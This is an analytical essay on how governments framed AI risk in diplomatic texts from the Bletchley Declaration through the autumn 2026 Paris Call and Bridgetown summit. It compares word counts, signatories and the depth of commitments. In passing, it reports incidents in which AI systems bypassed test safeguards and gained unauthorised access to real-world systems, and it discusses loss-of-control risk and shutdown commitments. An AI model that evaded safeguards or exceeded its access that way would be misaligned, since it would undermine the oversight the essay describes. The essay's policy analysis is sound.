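# How AI risk is framed in international diplomacy: catastrophe, competitiveness and inclusion

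## What a framing is, and what counts as a stable commitment

In the diplomacy of AI risk, governments, often joined by the companies that build AI, try to agree on what the technology endangers and what to do about it. Since 2023 officials have described the subject in three main ways. In the catastrophe framing, AI is primarily a possible source of mass harm, because people misuse it or lose control of it. In the competitiveness framing, it is primarily a source of national wealth and power that a country must not lose to rivals. The inclusion framing is primarily about who has access to AI, who benefits from it and who has a say in its rules. This framing comes up most in the Global South, the usual diplomatic term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific.

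The emphasis has moved between these framings more than once. This matters because governments and companies make promises about safety while one framing is popular and have to keep them when another is. Whether such promises last is an empirical question, but answering it requires some definitions first.

### Where the talks happen

The AI summit series is a set of meetings between governments and AI companies, held so far in Britain, South Korea, France and India. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) notes that the series has kept a regular rhythm without any formal structure and relies heavily on the host country. The host largely sets the agenda, so the theme can change whenever the host does. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states use the summits to share evidence, announce their own initiatives, and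 align national rules and company promises with each other.

Nearly every state is a member of the United Nations. It runs a scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in 2026. The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, has issued a code of conduct for AI developers. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The United States and China also talk directly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during a state visit in September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for AI incidents.

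### Framing

The idea of a framing comes from research on news and persuasion. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defined the term after finding that other researchers used it loosely. To frame something is to pick out some aspects of it and make them salient, meaning easier for an audience to notice, understand or remember. Someone who frames an issue fully defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news. Reporters presented a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side.

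What a speaker leaves out matters too. Entman's evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described this way, 72 percent chose the certain option. The experimenters then described the same programmes by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent now chose the certain option, though the outcomes were the same.

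That result can't be applied directly to diplomacy, because the subjects chose once, on the information in front of them, whereas a foreign ministry has its own experts and months to think. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the text's readers.

Suppose a company announces a new model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Diplomats can agree on that fact and still frame it in three different ways.

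| | Catastrophe | Competitiveness | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Criminals could use the model to shut down hospitals and power grids, or it could do damage that nobody ordered | A rival power could build or steal the same tool and gain the upper hand in espionage and war | Hospitals in poorer countries run the same software but cannot get the tool that would help repair it |
| Cause | Developers release models faster than anyone can test them | Rivals steal, and rules at home slow the country's own firms | A few firms in a few countries own the models and the computers |
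| Judgement | Releasing it untested is reckless | Falling behind is negligent | Keeping it from most of the world is unfair |
| Remedy | Tests before release, limits on access, warnings between governments | Faster development, export controls, deals with allies | Shared access, training, a seat where others write the rules |

These descriptions could all be true at once, but they can lead to conflicting remedies. A diplomat worried about catastrophe would see promptly warning a rival government about the flaws as an obvious safeguard, while one focused on national advantage would see it as helping the enemy.

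A dispute of this kind arose around the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The British hosts restricted the summit to the safety of the most advanced models, as Michael Frank recounts in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. In a speech in London on the first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, applied the vocabulary of catastrophe to a different problem. She described an elderly patient who loses his health cover to a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

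The framings overlap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes US Vice President JD Vance warning the Paris summit about "hostile foreign adversaries" who turn AI into a weapon. Vance was describing a danger, but he located it in rivals rather than in the model, so the speech belongs under competitiveness. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a comparison of African national AI strategies, found that every government in its sample presented AI as a means of development, with risk generally second. That fits the inclusion framing, but Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy and Rwanda wants to be the continent's hub, which are competitive aims as well.

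Political scientists also use the term securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures and getting an audience to accept that claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that this acceptance is essential. A minister who declares an emergency over AI but fails to convince parliament has framed AI as a threat without securitising it. The paper counts American export controls on computer chips as a successful securitisation, though the threat in that case was China.

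### Framing, interest and belief

A framing is what a government emphasises. An interest is what it wants, and a belief is what it thinks is true. The three often go together, but a government can adopt a framing it does not believe because the framing helps it get what it wants.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a news column whose writers recalled their background conversations with President Joe Biden's senior officials. The officials raised ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the writers recalled them saying bluntly in private that they calculated every move to keep China from winning. This recollection comes from one column and proves little about the administration as a whole, but it does show why speeches are an unreliable guide to a government's beliefs. Budgets, export rules and orders to its own agencies are better evidence.

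Framings can also influence beliefs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a US-China race to superintelligence. The paper adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel it has to start if the story takes hold. If that is right, a framing that is false when officials first adopt it can become true a few years later.

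### Frontier AI and loss of control

In diplomatic texts, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time ("general-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task). The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, uses a wider definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which also includes specialised models and the software agents and robots that run on them, and sets no numerical threshold. Lawmakers usually need a threshold, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites two examples. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training a model, and an executive order of Biden's set it at 10<sup>26</sup>. If the definition changes with the technology, a pledge to test frontier models covers different models each year, and a company can stop testing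 last year's models without breaking the pledge.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

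Officials who sign the same sentence may be promising different things, because they may understand terms such as "loss of control" and "safety" differently. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in the Chinese literature, only its general meaning, the opposite of control. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) examined the words associated with "safety" in official policy texts. It found that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as infrastructure for the state to govern as a whole.

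### Kinds of commitment

A safety commitment is a public promise by a state or company to do something that lowers AI risk, whether or not the promise is legally binding. From weakest to strongest, the main kinds are:

- A declaration of principles, in which governments state shared worries and aims. The Bletchley Declaration, with 28 countries and the EU as signatories, is the usual example.
- A company pledge, in which firms promise particular acts, as AI developers did at the Seoul summit when they undertook to set limits on acceptable risk. The main penalty for breaking one is embarrassment.
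- A testing institution. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its current name; Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. It has staff and a budget, so a government that loses interest must actually decide to cut it.
- An incident channel, through which governments warn each other when something goes wrong. This asks more of them, since a useful warning may contain things a government would rather keep to itself.
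- Binding law, meaning a treaty or statute that creates legal duties. The AI Act is binding on companies that sell in the EU. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, has drawn up a treaty on AI.

This ranking is rough. Scholars of international law grade agreements by how binding and precise they are, and by how far an outside body may interpret and enforce them. An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another, so a vague treaty may require less of its parties than an exact pledge. An unstaffed incident channel is weaker than a well-funded testing institute.

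Nearly all international commitments on AI safety are non-binding. Scholefield and colleagues observe that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of it into law.

In any new field, governments can agree on non-binding promises quickly, revise them when the facts change, and give up less sovereignty than they would under binding rules. Loose wording also lets states with different framings sign the same text, which they might refuse to do if it spelled out their duties. AI adds further difficulties because private companies are responsible for much of the conduct at issue and do not sign treaties, so a government has to pass a domestic law before it can promise much on their behalf. A binding rule also needs a test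 that shows whether someone has broken it, and Britain's institute has stated that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Scholefield and colleagues, however, report strong arguments for international agreements: AI's harms cross borders, checking compliance means following a global supply chain of chips, and competing states may neglect safety unless something holds them all back. But the competition that creates a need for binding rules also makes states reluctant to sign them.

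### Stability

A commitment is stable if its parties stay in it, later texts keep its content, the parties do what they promised on time, and its institutions keep the same task. A commitment can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so they have to be checked separately.

Comparing lists of signatories shows whether the parties have stayed, which is the easiest criterion to check. Counting only formal withdrawals can miss departures, because a state can leave a voluntary process by not signing the next document.

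For content, the method is to compare successive texts to see whether a particular promise reappears, loses its deadline or drops out. Counting keywords is not enough, because a search for one term can miss one government's version of a joint promise. After the September 2026 talks, the White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", short for super intelligence, President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's version uses "AI" instead. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions.

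Checking whether parties have kept a commitment requires a named act, a date and a public record, and many commitments lack at least one of these. For example, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements about the U.S.-China incident channel did not reveal who would staff it or what would follow an alert, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was working. The World Internet Conference also found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably settled domestic arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

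Institutions are harder to judge, because their names are an unreliable guide to what they do. The network in which national institutes test models together has dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change may reflect a new task or only a preference for different words. Better evidence comes from mandates, budgets and staff, and from whether the tests continue. Britain's institute, for example, published a report in December 2025 that drew on its evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems.

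### Breadth and depth

A commitment can pass all of these checks and still not matter much if it required little. Its breadth is the number of parties that sign it, and its depth is how far it makes them do what they would not have done anyway. The idea of depth comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), whose *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* answered scholars impressed by how reliably states keep their treaties. They imagine a school board member who goes to concerts to find out whether cuts in rehearsal time have hurt the school orchestras. The orchestras make few mistakes, so the board member concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may simply have switched to easier music. States likewise choose what their treaties require and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that the treaties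 required little.

Their worked example shows why deep treaties are hard to get. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other can only punish it by suspending cooperation for a while. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so deeper treaties need longer punishments. A cut of 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but no cut beyond 37.19 percent holds even if the punishment is permanent. These figures depend on the example's payoffs and don't apply to AI, but the reasoning does. A deep promise between rivals needs some way to leave a defector worse off, and voluntary declarations provide almost none.

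Measuring depth means estimating what the parties would have done without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest using the parties' conduct at the time of signing, or projecting the earlier trend forward, and they admit that both methods are crude. For a company that pledges to test its models, the baseline is the testing it already did, or would have done anyway to satisfy customers and avoid lawsuits.

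## How the signed texts changed between 2023 and 2026

Governments have signed a series of joint texts about AI since the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Because a joint text is a compromise, it is weak evidence of what any one government believes, but it shows which words the signatories would accept on a given date. The table compares six of these texts. The word counts leave out titles, headings and lists of names. The count for "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". The other counts include only whole words, so they exclude "innovative" and "accessible".

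| Text and date | Host | Signatories | US and China | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Control" | "Growth", "innovation" | "Inclusive", "access" | Most concrete duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Both | 18 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Support a research network on frontier AI safety |
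| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | South Korea | 10 countries and the EU | US only | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Support new or larger AI safety institutes and link them |
| Paris statement, 10–11 February 2025 | France | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; 61 countries by 13 February | China only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Run a platform for public-interest AI (founding members only) |
| New Delhi Declaration, 18–19 February 2026 | India | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | None beyond continued cooperation |
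| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | No summit; Norway and Finland head the list | 20 countries and the European Commission; 21 countries on 22 September | Neither | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Companies should test models before release (no company signed) |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | France | 6 countries and 10 companies; 9 countries and 9 companies on 10 November | Neither | 13 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Developers must be able to shut down models within their control |

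The "risk" column changes most, falling from 18 to zero and then rising to 13. The column for growth and innovation hardly changes until September 2026. Governments used those words four times at Bletchley and four times in New Delhi, though the later text is somewhat shorter. Between 2023 and early 2026, then, governments mostly stopped writing about danger but continued to write about growth.

Inclusion words are also equally common in the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but their meaning changed. At Bletchley, "inclusive" often described how countries would work together, as in "inclusive dialogue" or an "inclusive research network". In New Delhi, "access" meant obtaining AI itself and the tools and knowledge needed to use it.

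### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley text comes close to a complete catastrophe framing and contains all four of Entman's elements. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They attributed this risk to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" and proposed safety testing, evaluations and shared research as remedies.

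The governments promised much less than this language might suggest. They resolved to support the research network, to build risk-based policies at home while accepting that national approaches might differ, and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities, but did not require companies to submit models for testing or commit to testing any themselves.

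In Seoul six months later, leaders called AI safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The words "catastrophic" and "control", used in the Bletchley text, no longer appeared. "Risk" remained in four places, two of them in the stock phrase "risk-based approach". The group also shrank to ten countries and the EU, all of which had been at Bletchley. The eighteen Bletchley countries outside the group included China, India, Brazil and Kenya.

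Yet the Seoul leaders went further than Bletchley on one practical point. They backed efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, promised to encourage networks between them, and attached an annex on coordinating that work, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They also noted companies' safety pledges from the same summit. On the second day ministers took up the same three priorities, and in the statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications they called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". The fall from 18 mentions of risk to four therefore overstates how far governments had retreated by mid-2024, because they were also doing more to set up bodies that could study the dangers.

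The change of subject is much clearer in the Paris statement of February 2025. Participants listed their priorities as wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international coordination. The statement uses "risk" only once, in connection with "information integrity", which is about false or manipulated content. Two of its four uses of "safety" refer to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, whose role the signatories commended. Their plans for the future concerned other subjects and included a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory of AI's energy use and a network of observatories to track its effects on work.

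The signatory list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, including China. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the number at 61. The United States and Britain did not sign. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), they argued that the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security.

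The G7's texts changed in a similar way. The group's voluntary code of conduct, produced by the Hiroshima process in 2023, emphasized finding and reducing risks, and the leaders at Seoul said they would continue to support it. In June 2025, at Kananaskis in Canada, G7 leaders titled their AI statement "AI for Prosperity" and focused on getting small firms and public services to adopt the technology. France hosted the G7 in 2026, and the signatories of that November's Paris Call credited the Hiroshima process and the G7's AI meeting at Evian with laying the groundwork for their text.

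CEPA observed that the New Delhi declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety", which the Bletchley governments used repeatedly. The full text in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) is roughly 800 words long and contains neither word, even in a heading or as part of a compound. It also omits "control", while "voluntary" occurs ten times. Six times the signatories "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook, a diplomatic formula for acknowledging that something exists without promising to act on it.

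CEPA slightly qualifies its finding by noting that the governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems in a part of the declaration on "Secure and Trusted AI". Security can overlap with safety, since a model that criminals can hijack is dangerous as well as faulty. But the signatories did not name any harm, catastrophic or otherwise, that insecure AI might cause, and their solutions were "industry-led voluntary measures", technical fixes and policies that enable innovation.

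The New Delhi Declaration had very broad support, though sources disagree on the number of endorsements. News On Air's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 on 21 February. The embassy's list has 89, made up of 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91 countries and organisations, which CEPA shortens to "some 91 countries". The totals most likely differ because governments kept adding their names after the summit.

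### The return of risk in autumn 2026

Seven months after New Delhi, and after incidents in which AI systems had bypassed the safeguards in their tests, a smaller group returned to the subject of risk. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) uses the word "risk" five times in about 240 words. That is a slightly higher rate than in the Bletchley Declaration, which is roughly five times as long.

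The text is also much blunter. The leaders wanted "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to judge a model properly, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They urged UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI crossed agreed levels of capability. None of the four earlier summit declarations uses the word "mandatory" or mentions such an institution.

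The call is weak because of who signed it. On 21 September the list had leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Most of the leading frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so the signatories were largely asking for tests on firms that other governments regulate. That is easy for a government to ask for and commits it to almost nothing at home. Their second demand, for common standards and shared incident reports, does apply to governments, but it has no deadline.

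By contrast, companies took part in the discussions on the Paris Call of 9 November and signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the ten companies that signed. Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), available from the Dutch government, refers to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". It also covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the earlier texts in the table contains the phrase "loss of control". Of the six texts, only Bletchley uses the word "catastrophic".

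Several promises in the Paris Call specify who will do what. Developers committed to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to having a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use. All participants agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments committed to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

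The details are looser. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements, whereas political leaders had demanded mandatory tests seven weeks earlier. The language may be milder because this time the firms had to agree to their own duties. But France had also stayed out of the September call, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted, and may have preferred milder language anyway. The shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control". A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot switch off the copies, so for open-weight developers the clause stops applying at release. The participants also agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with early warning. Stanciuc reported that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought the declaration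 was too weak, and also noted that it set no shared limits on risk.

The wording of the Paris Call differs slightly between published versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where the participants want quick results. The host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to that list, as does the Dutch version. The Canadian page may preserve an earlier draft. Verification means checking whether others keep their commitments, so anyone who wants to hold a signatory to it would first need to find out which version that signatory regards as final.

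The list of supporters grew quickly. According to the Canadian page of 9 November, the supporting countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the statement was still open. The Dutch page of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but lists nine companies where the Canadian page lists ten, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. By 23 November the total was 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to a video message by President Emmanuel Macron reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Macron was counting people, so the 18 leaders may represent fewer than 18 countries. In September, for example, both Finland's president and its prime minister signed.

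That message went to the last of the autumn meetings, the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Barbados and the UN co-hosted the summit on 23 November, and it ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite the title, the summit mainly asked for money. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the summit urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

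### The same governments, different texts

The table probably doesn't show governments changing their minds, because many of the same countries endorsed texts that framed AI differently. Of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi one; only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list. Almost every government that warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 therefore accepted a text without the word "risk" in 2026. Of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control that September, 16 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya.

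Some ministers probably became more worried between February and September, since the Call cited recent incidents. But a government can sign two very different texts without changing its mind if neither has much consequence for it. It can sign whatever text the host could get agreed, as a courtesy to the host. This explanation fits the overlap in signatories well. If it is right, a signature shows that a government found the text acceptable but reveals little about its priorities.

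The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, appear together as signatories on only two of the six texts, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. Of the six, Bletchley mentions risk most often and New Delhi least often, but both left each government free to carry on as before. China also signed the Paris statement of 2025, which was similarly undemanding, but neither of the autumn calls. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Trump administration has signed only one of the four texts since, the New Delhi Declaration.

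The autumn texts also differ from the earlier ones in how they were drafted. A summit host invites many governments and then looks for wording they can all accept. The Call for Control and the Paris Call began with small groups that already wanted to write about risk, and others could join if they agreed. This method will produce stronger language even if average opinion among the world's governments has not changed. The number of countries backing a text is therefore a fairer measure of how far the catastrophe framing had returned, and the Call for Control had fewer than a quarter as many as the New Delhi Declaration.

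There is some evidence of wider concern. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Some may have been concerned about lost jobs or being left behind, however, so the figure does not show that all 135 shared the Call's fears.

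### Why the emphasis moved

Much of the change in the signed texts before September 2026 reflects which government hosted each meeting, because each host set the agenda and also wanted the meeting to serve domestic purposes.

Britain wanted to lead on the safety of frontier models. The government told Parliament that before Bletchley it had encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies and had launched what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute. A declaration about frontier risk gave that institute an international purpose. South Korea wanted its own institute and a place for its industry. According to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*, Yoon Suk-yeol used the Seoul meeting to promote a Korean institute and to call for an AI ecosystem that was "safe, innovative, and inclusive", a phrase also used in the title of the Seoul declaration.

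France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. The summit's statement favours open models and warns against market concentration. Both positions suit a country whose AI companies are trying to catch up with larger American ones, although many governments without such companies hold them too. Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that India was the first host from the Global South. India's declaration follows the summit's seven "chakras", or pillars, which include skills, wider access and the sharing of AI resources. The pillar closest to safety is the one on trustworthy AI.

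Elections changed the governments of Britain and the United States between the Seoul and Paris summits. The Conservatives, who had created the summit series, lost power to Labour in July 2024, and Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. The American change had the clearer effect. CEPA describes the new administration's message in Paris as a call to scale fast, spend big and avoid constraints. Vance attacked Europe's regulation at the summit and warned about foreign adversaries.

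The British case is harder to reconcile with the idea that governments were losing interest in danger. Labour ministers refused to sign a text that had almost nothing on risk, partly because they thought it too weak on security. They endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, did not sign the Call for Control in September, and had joined the Paris Call by 10 November. Stanciuc reported in September that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. A party's general attitude to AI does not predict these decisions very well. The choice of host and the other issues under negotiation at the time may have mattered more.

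Investment announcements accompanied the summits in both Paris and New Delhi. CEPA recounts that the European Commission arrived in Paris in 2025 with its InvestAI plan and France with a commitment of €109 billion, so the meeting became a contest over who could pay for computing power. In the United States, Project Stargate aimed for $500 billion. Nolan's headline about New Delhi mentioned a $200 billion boost. A host courting investors has an obvious reason not to issue a declaration that treats their product as a hazard. The only evidence that this motive shaped the texts is that the announcements and the softer language came at the same time, and a wider enthusiasm for AI could explain both.

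France hosted twice, which helps test these explanations. Macron was president at both meetings, and both took place in Paris. Participants mentioned risk once in the text they signed in February 2025 and 13 times in the one they signed in November 2026, a difference that the host's identity cannot explain. By late 2026 governments had seen AI systems gain unauthorised access to real-world systems, and Macron was writing publicly of "real risks to our collective security". The type of meeting had also changed. Around 50 participants joined the 2026 meeting to discuss safety, while the 2025 summit drew people from over 100 countries to discuss subjects ranging from energy to employment. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes, but it suggests that hosts respond to events and do not simply impose a fixed national preference.

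CEPA had concluded after New Delhi that the summits were now organised around growth and competition. Switzerland was due to host in 2027, with the United Arab Emirates as partner for 2028. CEPA's conclusion may still prove right for the summits, but all three autumn texts came from outside the series. Governments that wanted to discuss catastrophe held separate meetings or published a letter instead of waiting for the next summit or trying to change its agenda.

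### Texts that mix the framings

Word counts are a crude way to sort these texts, since most combine framings and some words count for the wrong one. Two of the four uses of "access" in the Call for Control are unrelated to inclusion. One refers to AI systems gaining unauthorised access to computers, and the other to evaluators who need access to models. The Paris Call does not use the word, yet its participants opened by hoping for AI that is "widely available to all", and wanted evaluation methods to become "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". Only two of the Paris Call's four uses of "control" concern AI escaping human control. Another comes from the title of the September text, and the fourth describes what a developer is able to shut down.

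The other two uses of "access" in the Call for Control are about inclusion. The leaders who signed it wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They also asked governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. These clauses made it easier for the presidents of Kenya and South Africa to sign beside the German chancellor, because oversight that only rich countries can carry out would leave poorer ones dependent on tests done by others. But if an evaluator finds a model too dangerous to release widely, oversight and access conflict, and the leaders did not say which should come first.

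The second framing in the Paris Call is economic. The participants described their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and they wanted independent evaluation partly because trust would "enable wider adoption of AI". Governments recognised that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. Their reasons included protecting those affected and giving AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". This framing presents safety as something that helps firms sell, which is probably why Microsoft and OpenAI signed a declaration about loss of control. But the argument supports only the safety measures that customers or investors value, so it gives a company no reason to delay a profitable model because of a danger that buyers cannot see.

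In his message to Bridgetown, Macron went further and argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could enter markets. If applied consistently, such a rule would penalize defectors, which voluntary declarations do not. So far it is only a proposal, and the Paris Call contains no such rule.

The Bridgetown summit went furthest in linking danger and inclusion. More than 250 delegates came from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua. In the same report, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, calls safety and inclusion inseparable because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under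 human control. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of specialised AI chips so that every country would have basic computing power.

Some of what Mottley wanted would also give a small state direct leverage over a foreign company. She was asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off a laboratory's models in an emergency, and whether the laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She said yes to both, and argued that the power to stop using a model "has to be a condition of the sale". That power would suit both people who fear runaway AI and people who resent depending on foreign suppliers.

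António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, combined the two concerns by asking member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, along with support so that every country could put them into practice. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who also spoke by video, said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread needed to accelerate, above all in the Global South.

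## The case for putting catastrophe first

The governments that returned to the subject of risk in autumn 2026 were taking up an argument that some AI researchers had made for years. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could cause mass harm, because people misuse it or because its developers lose control of it.
2. That harm would cross borders.
3. No state can prevent it alone.
4. Nobody could undo some of it.
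5. Diplomats should therefore settle limits on frontier AI before they turn to other matters.

Arguments about misuse and loss of control start from the same premise but call for different remedies. A government that fears misuse wants to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, so it may be happy for one well-guarded company to hold them. That arrangement would not reassure a government that fears loss of control, because the company itself could lose control of the models.

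Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the points about borders and joint action to the UN Security Council in September 2026. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) quotes him describing a danger that "none can contain alone". Norway and Kenya plainly can't, because their governments have no authority over the leading developers. The claim is less clearly true of the United States, which could make many of the most capable models safer by passing a domestic law, whatever other countries did. But Washington can't, on its own, stop a foreign developer from reaching the same capabilities later.

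The strongest argument for putting limits first is that some harms, such as deaths in an epidemic, are irreversible, whereas a parliament can repeal a bad subsidy. But delay can also do permanent harm. If limits on AI hold back a medicine by two years, patients it could have saved will die in the meantime. Supporters of limits can answer that narrow limits on the most dangerous capabilities would delay few medicines, and that a large enough catastrophe would end medical progress too. That answer works better for a ban on AI-designed bioweapons than for a general slowdown.

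### Who makes the argument

Supporters disagree about how much to ask for. Bengio counts concentration of power as a major threat, alongside misuse and loss of control, and this rules out some tempting solutions. For example, handing all frontier AI to a single trusted government might reduce misuse but would give that government enormous power over everyone else.

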